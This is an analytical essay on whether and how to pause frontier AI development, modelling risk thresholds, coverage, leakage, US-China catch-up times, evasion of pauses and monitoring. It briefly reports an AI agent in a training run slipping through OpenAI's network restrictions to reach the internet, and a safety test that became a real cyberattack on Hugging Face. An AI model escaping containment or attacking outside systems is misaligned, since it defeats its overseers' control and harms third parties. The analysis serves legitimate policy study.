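For the pause that moves compute to safety, halving the productivity of safety research raises the threshold by only four percentage points. The pause becomes hard to justify only if safety research achieves very little. For someone who thinks the fitted rate, half that rate and no progress are equally likely, the relevant f is the average, 0.42, which gives a threshold of 12%.

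A cap on monthly hazard is more sensitive to research productivity. If Gan sets the cap so that it uses a year of delay, the cap lowers the risk by 60 points when productivity is 1.5 times the fitted value but raises it by 21 points when productivity is half the fitted value. When research is weak, the lab has to move very slowly to stay under the cap, so the total risk can rise over the extra months even though each month's risk stays low.

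Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, as Gan acknowledges. His rate of 8.3% a month, which removes about 64% of later hazard in a year, is simply the rate that reproduces the AI Futures Project's 40%. McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year implies a fall in the hazard of only about 3% a year. In Gan's scenario with fixed compute, a twelve-month pause at that slower rate would avert less than 1% of the loss, too little to justify a cost of 5.

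The two rates apply to different conditions, since McAleese's guess was not about a takeoff in which AI systems do much of the work. Amodei argues that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. But he does not say how much a month of that research lowers the chance of catastrophe, which can't be worked out from a general increase in productivity.

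Measuring how a temporary pause changes the risk of catastrophe would require evidence on how much the research done during the pause lowers the danger of current models, and how much of that protection carries over to stronger ones. Researchers can test current models for deception, attempts to escape control and other failures, and see whether new methods make these failures rarer. In Gan's scenario, however, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of the takeoff, and researchers cannot yet test the models that would exist then.

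## A pause that covers only some developers

Gan's model of a temporary pause has a single lab, so halting that lab halts all dangerous research. In practice, several companies and at least two countries build frontier models, and some of them would openly stay out of a pause. A pause's coverage is the share of the total danger that comes from the developers who take part.

Suppose five equally dangerous developers together create a 75% risk of catastrophe in a genuine takeoff, and a pause eliminates the hazard from four of them. The hazards of different developers add up, so the cumulative hazard falls by 80%, from 1.386 to 0.277. The risk falls to 1 − exp(−0.277), or 24%, so f is 1 − 24/75 = 0.68.

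Effectiveness is lower than coverage because more than one developer might have caused a catastrophe. If the fifth developer is going to lose control of its AI anyway, stopping the other four does not save the world. If P0 is the risk without a pause and g is the share of the hazard that the pause removes, the risk with the pause is

P1 = 1 − (1 − P0)^(1 − g)

With P0 at 75%, a cost of 5 and a loss of 100, the results are:

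| Coverage | Risk with pause | f | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 5% |
| 90% | 13% | 0.83 | 6% |
| 80% | 24% | 0.68 | 7% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.33 | 15% |
| 20% | 67% | 0.11 | 47% |
| 10% | 71% | just under 0.05 | never act |

At a lower initial risk, two developers would rarely both cause a catastrophe, so f is closer to the coverage. With P0 at 10% and coverage of 80%, f is 0.79.

A catastrophe at one AI developer could harm everyone, including the people who paid for the pause, whereas frost damage to one grower's blossom does not hurt anyone else's trees. If developers responsible for half of the AI danger pause at half the cost, f is only 0.33 and the threshold is 2.5/33.3, or 7.5%, compared with 5% for growers. Developers also have less reason to join, because each pays for its own pause but shares the protection with the whole world.

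Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, is more pessimistic about gaps in coverage. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a joint interview with Singer (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht argues that if even one major developer defects, the world still faces almost as much risk. If each developer poses a separate hazard, and these add up, Leicht's claim holds only when the defector accounts for most of the danger. But the catastrophe may instead come from whichever developer first builds a sufficiently powerful system. In that case, if each developer would be equally likely to lose control of it, one defector leaves the risk at 75% and the pause only delays it.

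### Leakage

A partial pause may also change what developers outside it do. Climate economists have studied the same problem with carbon taxes. A tax in one country can move steel and cement production abroad. It can also reduce demand for fuel, which lowers the world price and leads other countries to burn more. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions abroad as a share of the reduction at home. Branger and Quirion reviewed 25 modelling studies in 2014 and found that, when countries did not also tax the carbon in imports, most estimates of this rate were between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%.

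For an AI pause, leakage is the extra dangerous work that outsiders do because of the pause, as a share of the work it halts. If this extra work is as dangerous as the work it replaces, a pause with coverage c and leakage ℓ removes a share c(1 − ℓ) of the hazard. With coverage of 80%, the results are:

| Leakage | Risk with pause | f | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 15% | 0.80 | 6% |
| 0 | 24% | 0.68 | 7% |
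| 14% | 35% | 0.53 | 9% |
| 50% | 56% | 0.25 | 20% |
| 100% | 75% | 0 | never act |

If developers outside the pause are less careful, the pause can fail at a lower leakage rate. When their work is twice as dangerous as the work it replaces, 50% leakage cancels all the protection, and higher leakage makes the pause harmful.

Nobody has measured leakage for an AI pause, and it could be positive or negative. Developers outside the pause could speed up because customers, investors and researchers move to them, or because they see a chance to take the lead. They could also slow down because they have less to copy. The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. It adds that China might also choose to slow down because it too wants AI development to be safe.

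The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown could increase the American lead. American companies cannot yet protect their models from other governments' spies, so if they race to superhuman AI, China may obtain it soon afterwards. Slowing down could make the lead larger when it matters most, but only if the companies use the time to improve their security.

### How long a lead lasts

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up after an American halt. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan extends his takeoff model to two countries and explains how both estimates could be right.

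Suppose the leader halts with a capability gap of G₀ over the follower. Each month, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount, a, and copying the leader closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. The gap G therefore changes at the rate

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Copying slows down as the follower approaches the leader, because there is less left to copy. Solving the equation gives a gap after t months of

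G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × exp(−δt) − a/δ

The gap reaches zero when exp(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. The catch-up time is therefore

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower was keeping pace until then, it was advancing at a speed of a + δG₀, so it was G₀/(a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by this lead gives

T/lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

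With very little copying, u is close to zero and the ratio is 1, so a six-month lead lasts six months. With u = 3.9, copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress and the ratio is 2, so a six-month lead lasts 12 months. The follower closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months and takes another six months to close the rest.

Gan's model uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 12-month catch-up time as an input. From this, he calculates how much of the follower's progress would have to come from copying for the estimate to be consistent with a given lead. The share is 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

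The calculation so far holds research speeds constant. Gan's full model also lets computing power grow and lets better AI speed up research. In that version, copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. If it supplied less and the follower's own research made up the difference, a six-month lead would run out sooner:

| Share of follower's progress from copying | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
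| 81% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months |
| None | 6.0 months |
| None, and as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 months |

A leader that slows down can stay ahead longer than one that halts. If it advances at speed v, the gap moves towards (v − a)/δ, which is positive whenever v is greater than a, the speed of the follower's own research. The leader has to match only that research, because copying can never take the follower past it. In Gan's full model, the follower's own research is about 13% as fast as the leader's at the same capability and date. Since research speed grows with the square root of computing power, the leader can stay ahead until it finishes the takeoff with only about 0.85% of its compute on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. But its lead then shrinks almost to nothing, leaving no time to react if the follower unexpectedly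 speeds up.

### A leader and a follower in a takeoff

Gan next calculates the risk of a catastrophe in either country. In his model, the follower starts six months behind the leader, learns about safety half as fast and always races. He assumes that the danger ends everywhere when the first country completes the takeoff. The table shows his results converted to f and the threshold for a cost of 5. L = 100 is now the average loss in a race between the two countries.

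| Measure | Risk | Part that comes from the follower | f | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 13 points | – | – |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 10 points | 0.64 | 8% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and uses all compute for customers | 71% | 18 points | 0.11 | 44% |
| Leader limits capability research to 5% of compute, with 25% for safety | 41% | 31 points | 0.49 | 10% |
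| Leader uses only older models for research | 87% | 36 points | −0.09 | never act |
| Leader caps its monthly risk | 97% | 47 points | −0.21 | never act |

If both countries pause for 12 months and continue safety research, the risk is 27%, so f is 0.66. A pause by the leader alone reduces the risk nearly as much because it comes early. The follower spends that year reaching the level at which the leader stopped, where models are still fairly safe. It then stops copying, while the leader resumes with four times the computing power it had at the start and finishes first.

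A 12-month agreement therefore averts only 2.5 more of the loss than a unilateral pause of the same length. The main advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer. A leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead, but a mutual pause reduces the risk to 7% if it lasts 24 months and to 2.3% if it lasts 36. Suppose that a two-year mutual pause costs 10 and the leader's one-year pause costs 5. The mutual pause averts 27.5 more of the loss than the leader's pause, so it is the better choice if the chance of a genuine takeoff is above about 18%.

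These results depend on the speed of the takeoff. If the takeoff would last 36 months at full speed rather than 18, a race has an 87% risk. The leader's best unilateral pause reduces that risk only to 49%, so its f is 0.44 instead of 0.64. A two-year mutual pause still has an f of 0.70.

### Why slowing down late can backfire

The two measures with a negative f, both from the AI Futures Project, reduce the danger from the leader's own models. When Gan ignores the follower, the cap lowers the risk from 75% to 65%, and the limit to older models lowers it to 68%.

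Both measures slow the leader most towards the end of the takeoff, when its models are most dangerous. That gives the follower time to almost catch up, with less safety knowledge for models that are just as capable. Under the cap, the follower's share of the total risk rises from 13 points to 47. The leader's slower finish also delays the point at which the danger is assumed to end. Limiting capability research to 5% of compute works better because it spreads the delay over the whole takeoff.

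The follower causes only about a sixth of the risk in a full-speed race, so the leader's coverage appears to be 84%. But under the cap on monthly risk, the follower causes almost half of a larger total. Coverage measured before a slowdown can be far too high because outsiders become more dangerous as they catch up.

Gan's results are a weaker objection to a cap that can change. The AI Futures Project suggests setting its risk limit at a level the United States could achieve alone, then relaxing it if China accelerates. Gan's cap is fixed, and his leader keeps to it even as its lead disappears. On the other hand, his model includes the benefit of giving the follower less to copy when the leader slows down, but omits the leakage that a pause would cause by encouraging the follower to invest more.

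### Whether the first arrival ends the danger

Gan assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere. This could hold if, for example, that country made a "defensive intervention". With safe and very capable AI, it might be able to protect the world from a rival's unsafe models, or stop the rival from building them. But it would have to act quickly, and a nuclear-armed rival might resist. If it cannot or will not intervene, the rival's work continues to pose a danger.

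When both countries run the takeoff to its end, the results are much worse:

| Measure | Risk if first arrival ends the danger | f | Risk if both finish | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | – | 99% | – |
| Leader pauses for 12 months, with safety research | 29% | 0.64 | 94% | 0.05 |
| Both countries pause for 24 months | 7% | 0.91 | 79% | 0.20 |
| Leader limits capability research to 5% of compute, with 25% for safety | 41% | 0.49 | 86% | 0.13 |
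| Leader limits capability research to 0.85% of compute, with 25% for safety | 67% | 0.16 | 67% | 0.32 |

At a cost of 5, the leader's 12-month pause is no longer clearly worthwhile, because its effectiveness is roughly the minimum needed to justify that cost. The strictest limit on research becomes the best option in the table. It stretches the takeoff to 47 months, which leaves the follower less to copy and more time to learn about safety. Both countries then finish at about the same time.

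For someone who thinks the two assumptions are equally likely, the average risk is 89.5% in a race and 61.5% if the leader pauses. The pause's effectiveness, f, is 0.31, and the threshold is about 16%. The 24-month mutual pause has an average risk of 43%, so its f is 0.52.

If the follower will continue to pose a danger, sharing safety research makes a unilateral pause much more effective. A 12-month pause by the leader reduces the risk from 94% to 62% (f = 0.34) when the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader normally does. It reduces the risk to 47% (f = 0.50) when the follower keeps its slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A country that pauses alone therefore has a strong reason to share its safety research, even with a rival, as long as the research does not also help the rival build stronger models.

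### Outsiders in late 2026

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the best Chinese models were only a few months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December, Sebastian Raschka compared scores on standard tests and found that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If the lead is three months and followers combine copying and their own research in the same mix as in the simple formula, a leader that halts would stay ahead for only six months. But leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so their lead in research may be longer than their lead in public models.

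China seems to be much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November that one of the country's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* also describes the democracies' lead in compute as substantial, though Anthropic campaigns for the export controls that help preserve it. A gap in computing power gives a paused leader more time, because a follower with less computing power advances more slowly once it has nothing left to copy.

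China's progress may depend heavily on copying. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that three American security agencies accused Chinese developers in September of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. Reuters reported in November that an American official saw distillation as the main reason China was closing the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A six-month lead would last a year only if distillation and other copying were the main source of China's progress. Otherwise, China would catch up sooner.

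China's government rejected Amodei's call for pacing. A foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had called for cooperation with China on pacing while supporting restrictions on its access to advanced chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Castillo and Chan that this leaves Chinese officials wondering what such cooperation would look like.

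However, China does not dismiss the danger. In the same month, it published a new edition of its AI safety framework. According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), the framework covers autonomous agents and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself. Singer, Leicht's colleague at Carnegie, thinks China's position could change if its companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

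The American government is also reluctant. In September, President Trump played down calls to slow AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Later that month, he and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI risks and Trump opposed global rules. China's account of the meeting does not describe any specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A safety channel could help the countries negotiate a pause, but neither has agreed to pause.

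Export controls may give the United States more time to pause alone but make an agreement less likely. Gan models hardware restrictions as a 25% cut in the speed of the follower's own research. This lengthens the leader's longest possible pause from 12 months to 13.5 and reduces the risk from 29% to 24%. A 24-month agreement would reduce the risk to 7%. Even if controls ruled out an agreement, they would lower the average risk if the chance of an agreement without them was below 5/22, or about 23%.

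Better security has a larger effect in the model. Halving the rate of copying lengthens the longest pause to about 15 months and reduces the risk to 18%. By the same calculation, better security is worthwhile even if it rules out an agreement that had a 50% chance of happening. Protecting models from theft and distillation should also be easier to reconcile with an agreement than denying a rival chips. These comparisons rest on the assumption that the first arrival ends the danger, and they leave out the costs of the measures.

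### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, paused some of its most advanced work twice in 2026 while other developers carried on. In August it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its newest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks. Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that some work then resumed, but the largest planned training run stayed on hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

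OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the August pause. In July, a safety test of OpenAI's models turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety during the slowdown, as in the more effective kind of pause in Gan's model.

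The second pause came after an AI agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the public internet on 20 September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. It planned to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further. The pause ended on 1 October.

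Stopping the models' use of tools reduced the danger from existing models as well as from building stronger ones. Halting only training would have left capable agents running behind restrictions that had just failed. OpenAI also had a clear condition for restarting, because engineers can check whether they have closed a gap in a network. After a pause prompted by a suspected takeoff, it would be much harder to test whether it was safe to resume.

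A rough calculation suggests that a short pause by one company reduces the overall danger very little. Suppose three equally dangerous companies are at the start of Gan's takeoff, and one pauses for two weeks while continuing its usual safety research. A month's pause by all three would lower the cumulative hazard by about 0.117, so one company pausing for about half as long lowers it by about 0.02. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 74.5%, and f is about 0.006.

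Such a pause would still be worthwhile if its cost were low enough. If a year's pause by all three companies costs 5, a two-week pause by one of them costs proportionally less, about 0.07. The threshold is then about 11%, the same as for the year-long pause with the usual safety research. OpenAI's actual pauses may have been more valuable than this, since each gave the company time to address a known weakness.

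Other companies did not have to join OpenAI's August slowdown. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasts the slowdown with the argument of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the real danger was the concentration of AI in a few companies. Meta kept going, which limited the pause's coverage, but this would count as leakage only if Meta increased its dangerous work because OpenAI had stopped.

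Commercial pressure would make a longer pause by a single company difficult. Liu reports that OpenAI's investors were already disappointed with its growth compared with Anthropic's. A company one month ahead of its closest rival could pause for about two months before losing its lead if the rival relied on copying as much as the follower in the simple formula, but for only one month if the rival relied entirely on its own research.

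## Evasion through other jurisdictions and undisclosed internal work

OpenAI announced both of its pauses and had its own reasons for them. A developer that stops only because a law or treaty requires it may be tempted to continue in secret. It might move the restricted work to a foreign subsidiary or a rented data centre abroad. It might also continue at home on models it never releases, or shift to research that the rule does not measure.

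### Why evasion is worse than open refusal

Suppose again that five equally dangerous developers create a 75% risk of catastrophe and four of them stop. The pause averts 68% of the expected loss, whether the fifth developer refused to join or joined and cheated. But the pause costs more if the fifth cheats. A developer that openly refuses still gives its customers better models, while one that cheats has to hide its results, so the public loses the benefits of all five research programmes. If a pause by all five costs 5, it costs about 4 with one open refusal, for a threshold of 5.9%, and still costs 5 with one secret cheat, for a threshold of 7.4%.

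The decision-maker also doesn't know that the threshold has risen. If half of the dangerous work secretly continues, f is 0.33 and the true threshold is 15%, but someone who believes everyone has stopped will use 5%. At a 10% chance that the signs are genuine, they think pausing has an expected expense of 5, compared with 10 for carrying on. Pausing actually has an expected expense of 11.7, so carrying on would have been better.

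Overestimating protection can also lead to choosing the wrong measure. Suppose a milder measure costs 2, averts a loss of 35, and is easy for inspectors to check. A full pause that seems to avert 100 looks like the best option at any probability above 5%. If half of the work secretly continues, the pause averts only 33 at more than twice the cost, so the milder measure is better at every probability.

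Secrecy hides the evidence that would correct these mistakes. When a developer carries on openly, others can see its new models and respond, for example by relaxing their own limits. When it carries on secretly, they have to judge what a lack of findings means. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is cheating. A year without findings lowers that chance to about 2% if monitoring would expose nine in ten cheats within a year, but only to 18% if it would expose one in ten.

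A government may also fail to learn whether the danger was real. When a pause removes none of the danger, the option to renew it lowers the threshold from 86% to 26%, but only if the government learns from the first pause whether the danger was real. If the developers with the best evidence hide their work, the threshold could stay at 86%.

### Computing power out of sight

A rule that applies to data centres in one country does not stop a company from working elsewhere. A rule that applies to the company wherever it operates formally covers that work, but inspectors then need access to buildings abroad. IFP thinks governments may already be able to enforce limits at home through the threat of legal action. Countries that want to rely on each other's restraint would probably need stronger ways to check it.

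Even a small hidden programme could preserve much of a developer's progress. In Gan's model, the speed of research grows with the square root of computing power, so a developer that secretly keeps a quarter of its research compute running keeps half of its speed. Total compute also doubles every six months. The table shows what this means for a developer that spent half of its compute on capability research before the pause:

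| Time since the pause began | Share of compute needed to regain the original speed | Speed if 5% of compute is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 32% of original |
| 1 year | 12.5% | 63% |
| 2 years | 3.1% | 126% |
| 3 years | 0.8% | 253% |

An inspection system that overlooks 5% of a company's compute gives fairly good protection at first. After two years, the same system could miss a programme that runs faster than the one the pause was meant to stop. If the pause also prevented companies from adding chips, the hidden share would remain as inadequate for such a programme as it was at the start.

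### What outsiders can see

Public releases are a poor guide to what a company has built. In December 2026 Anthropic voluntarily published a chart that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Anthropic was not evading anything, since no pause was in force.

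The law requires companies to disclose very little about their internal AI work. IFP reported in August that no disclosure requirement covered most of the information relevant to automated AI research. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make frontier companies publish safety frameworks that apply to internal models, but neither requires anything specific to automated research. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its models attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, who may be the most likely source of evidence about a secret programme.

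Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to send the Department of Commerce confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that show, unprompted, the ability to speed up AI research substantially. Both would give the government information that the public does not have, but a company determined to cheat could file a false report.

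Anthropic has proposed publishing more about its internal work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The compute figures would be especially useful for checking compliance with a pause. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have.

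In an assessment published in November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used such access to examine whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

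The main measurement was a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

The company cooperated with this investigation, which still left a wide range. Evaluators with similar precision could probably tell a complete halt from full-speed research, but they might not notice that a company had slowed by only 10% after promising 25%. A halt is therefore easier to verify than a modest slowdown, at least where evaluators can see all the work.

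In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the confidential details might help other developers speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted evidence, but the public could not check most of the reasoning behind them.

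Anthropic has good reason to worry about publishing research secrets, which would help its rivals and could increase the danger from developers outside a pause. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to know whether a company is keeping to a limit.

A company's public summary can also differ from its private analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

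METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a law had required a pause once AI doubled the speed of research, Anthropic's public report would have suggested that the company was safely below the limit.

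### Progress that a compute limit does not measure

A regulator could limit the computing power that a company uses to train any one model, since large training runs need many chips, which are easier to count than algorithmic improvements. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. He adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

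A pause that banned only training runs above 10^26 operations would have allowed most of those models. A fixed limit also weakens with time. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a run of 10^26 operations could produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10^26 at the start. To keep capability from rising, the regulator would have to cut the limit to a ninth of its original level, after first measuring algorithmic progress that companies prefer to keep secret.

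Compute can still matter despite these figures. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit for Anthropic's faster progress. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

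His calculation uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, cutting all research compute by 90% reduces progress to 35% of its former speed. A developer would need 6.6 times as much research labour to make up the difference. AI could supply some of that labour, but running the AI would also take compute. A limit on a company's total research compute is harder to defeat with better algorithms than a limit on each training run, because it also restricts the search for those algorithms. Enforcing it requires inspectors to know what the company is using all of its chips for.

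Limits could also apply directly to a measure of capability. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A better algorithm lowers the loss even if compute stays the same, so a limit on loss would cover some of the progress that a compute limit misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who considers pretraining loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

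Pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A company that had reached its limit on pretraining loss would have a reason to work harder on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or to use the time to find better training methods.

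In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a definition that works even if companies relabel their work. They would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they ignore activities that use very little compute. The simplest robust rule would count everything a company does as capability research, but it would also restrict safety research. They therefore exempt some narrow safety work and product development, and suggest dropping these exemptions if inspectors find them too hard to judge.

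Dropping them could weaken the pause, because a pause in Gan's model averts much more of the loss when companies can move their research compute to safety research. A stricter definition could therefore prevent evasion and still reduce f.

### How much monitoring deters a secret advance

Gan uses a simple game to work out how much monitoring would stop a country from secretly breaking a mutual pause. Two countries have agreed to halt capability research. If one advances in secret, the other has a limited time to find out and restart its own research before it loses its strategic position. Gan calls this time the response window, w. Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m per month, so the chance that it misses a secret advance for the whole window is exp(−mw). Here m and w have different meanings than in the formula for the value of a month.

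Gan assigns these illustrative values to the possible outcomes for a country:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| It advances alone and the rival finds out too late | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

These payoffs come from assuming that survival is worth 1 to each country and control over AI is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one gets away with cheating. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

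If monitoring exposes a cheat in time, the rival restarts and both countries race, which is worth 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × exp(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − exp(−mw))

Collecting the terms gives exp(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2. Taking logarithms then gives the monitoring needed for deterrence:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. With a response window of 12 months, the monitoring rate m must be at least 0.032 per month to deter cheating, or one finding every 31 months on average. At that rate, a country that tries a secret advance still succeeds 68% of the time. It is deterred because, compared with complying, it gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if monitoring exposes it.

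Monitoring that deters a rational cheat may therefore give little protection against one who tries anyway. Suppose one country values control at 8 instead of 4. A pause is then worth 4.3 to it, but cheating under the minimum level of monitoring is worth about 5.1, so it would cheat, and it would probably succeed. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take six times the minimum level of monitoring.

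The countries would not accept that much monitoring. Gan assumes that monitoring at level m costs each country 27m. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Even at that limit, monitoring would miss 51% of attempts at the start of the pause.

The game also requires a credible threat to restart if another country cheats. With Gan's values, a country that discovers a cheat prefers racing, worth 1.0, to waiting, worth 0.6. But in his takeoff model, a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. If governments believed that figure, the leader would prefer to keep waiting, and its threat to restart would not deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, the risk from a race falls enough to make the threat credible, and an agreement can hold from then until month 10.4.

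A government has an advantage when it deals with its own companies rather than a rival country, because it can punish them. If a penalty reduced the value of getting caught from 1.0 to zero, ξ would fall to 0.247 and the government could deter cheating with about a third less monitoring. Heavier penalties make attempts less likely, but only monitoring reduces their chance of success. If the government cut monitoring to the new minimum, an attempt would succeed 78% of the time.

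### Why protection weakens as a pause ages

The response window shrinks during a pause even if everyone complies. At the start, a follower that cheats would need 12 months to overtake the halted leader, the same catch-up time as in a race against a paused leader. But compute keeps growing, so a secret programme that begins later runs faster. The table combines Gan's figures with the chance of success if the countries never increase monitoring from its initial minimum:

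| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed per month | Chance that an attempt succeeds with initial monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 68% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 76% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 80% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 83% |

Once the window is shorter than 6.9 months, deterrence requires more monitoring than the 0.056 that the countries will pay for. The window reaches that length at month 18.9, after which voluntary cooperation can no longer hold in the model. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but the monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

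The exact date depends on values Gan chose for illustration. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts to month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. A one-month delay in restarting research brings the end forward to month 14.8. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and does not depend on copying, then at the start it can catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement is possible at the usual monitoring cost.

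Gan also assumes that overtaking a halted rival is valuable in itself. In his takeoff model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader still finishes the takeoff first if it resumes after 36 months as planned. A temporary lead might be useful in some situations, such as a military crisis. But if only finishing first matters, this kind of cheating is much less tempting.

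The effect on the cost–loss rule is easiest to see by treating each year of a mutual pause as a separate purchase. In Gan's model, the risk is 80% in a race, 27% after a one-year pause, 6.7% after two years and 2.3% after three. Let each year cost 5, and let the loss in a race be 100. Suppose also that there is an even chance each year that someone tries to cheat, and that a successful attempt cancels the protection gained that year. Using the chance of success at the start of each year gives:

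| Year of pause | Loss averted if everyone complies | Threshold | Loss averted with possible cheating | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 66 | 8% | 44 | 11% |
| Second | 25 | 20% | 16 | 32% |
| Third | 5.5 | 91% | 3.2 | never act |

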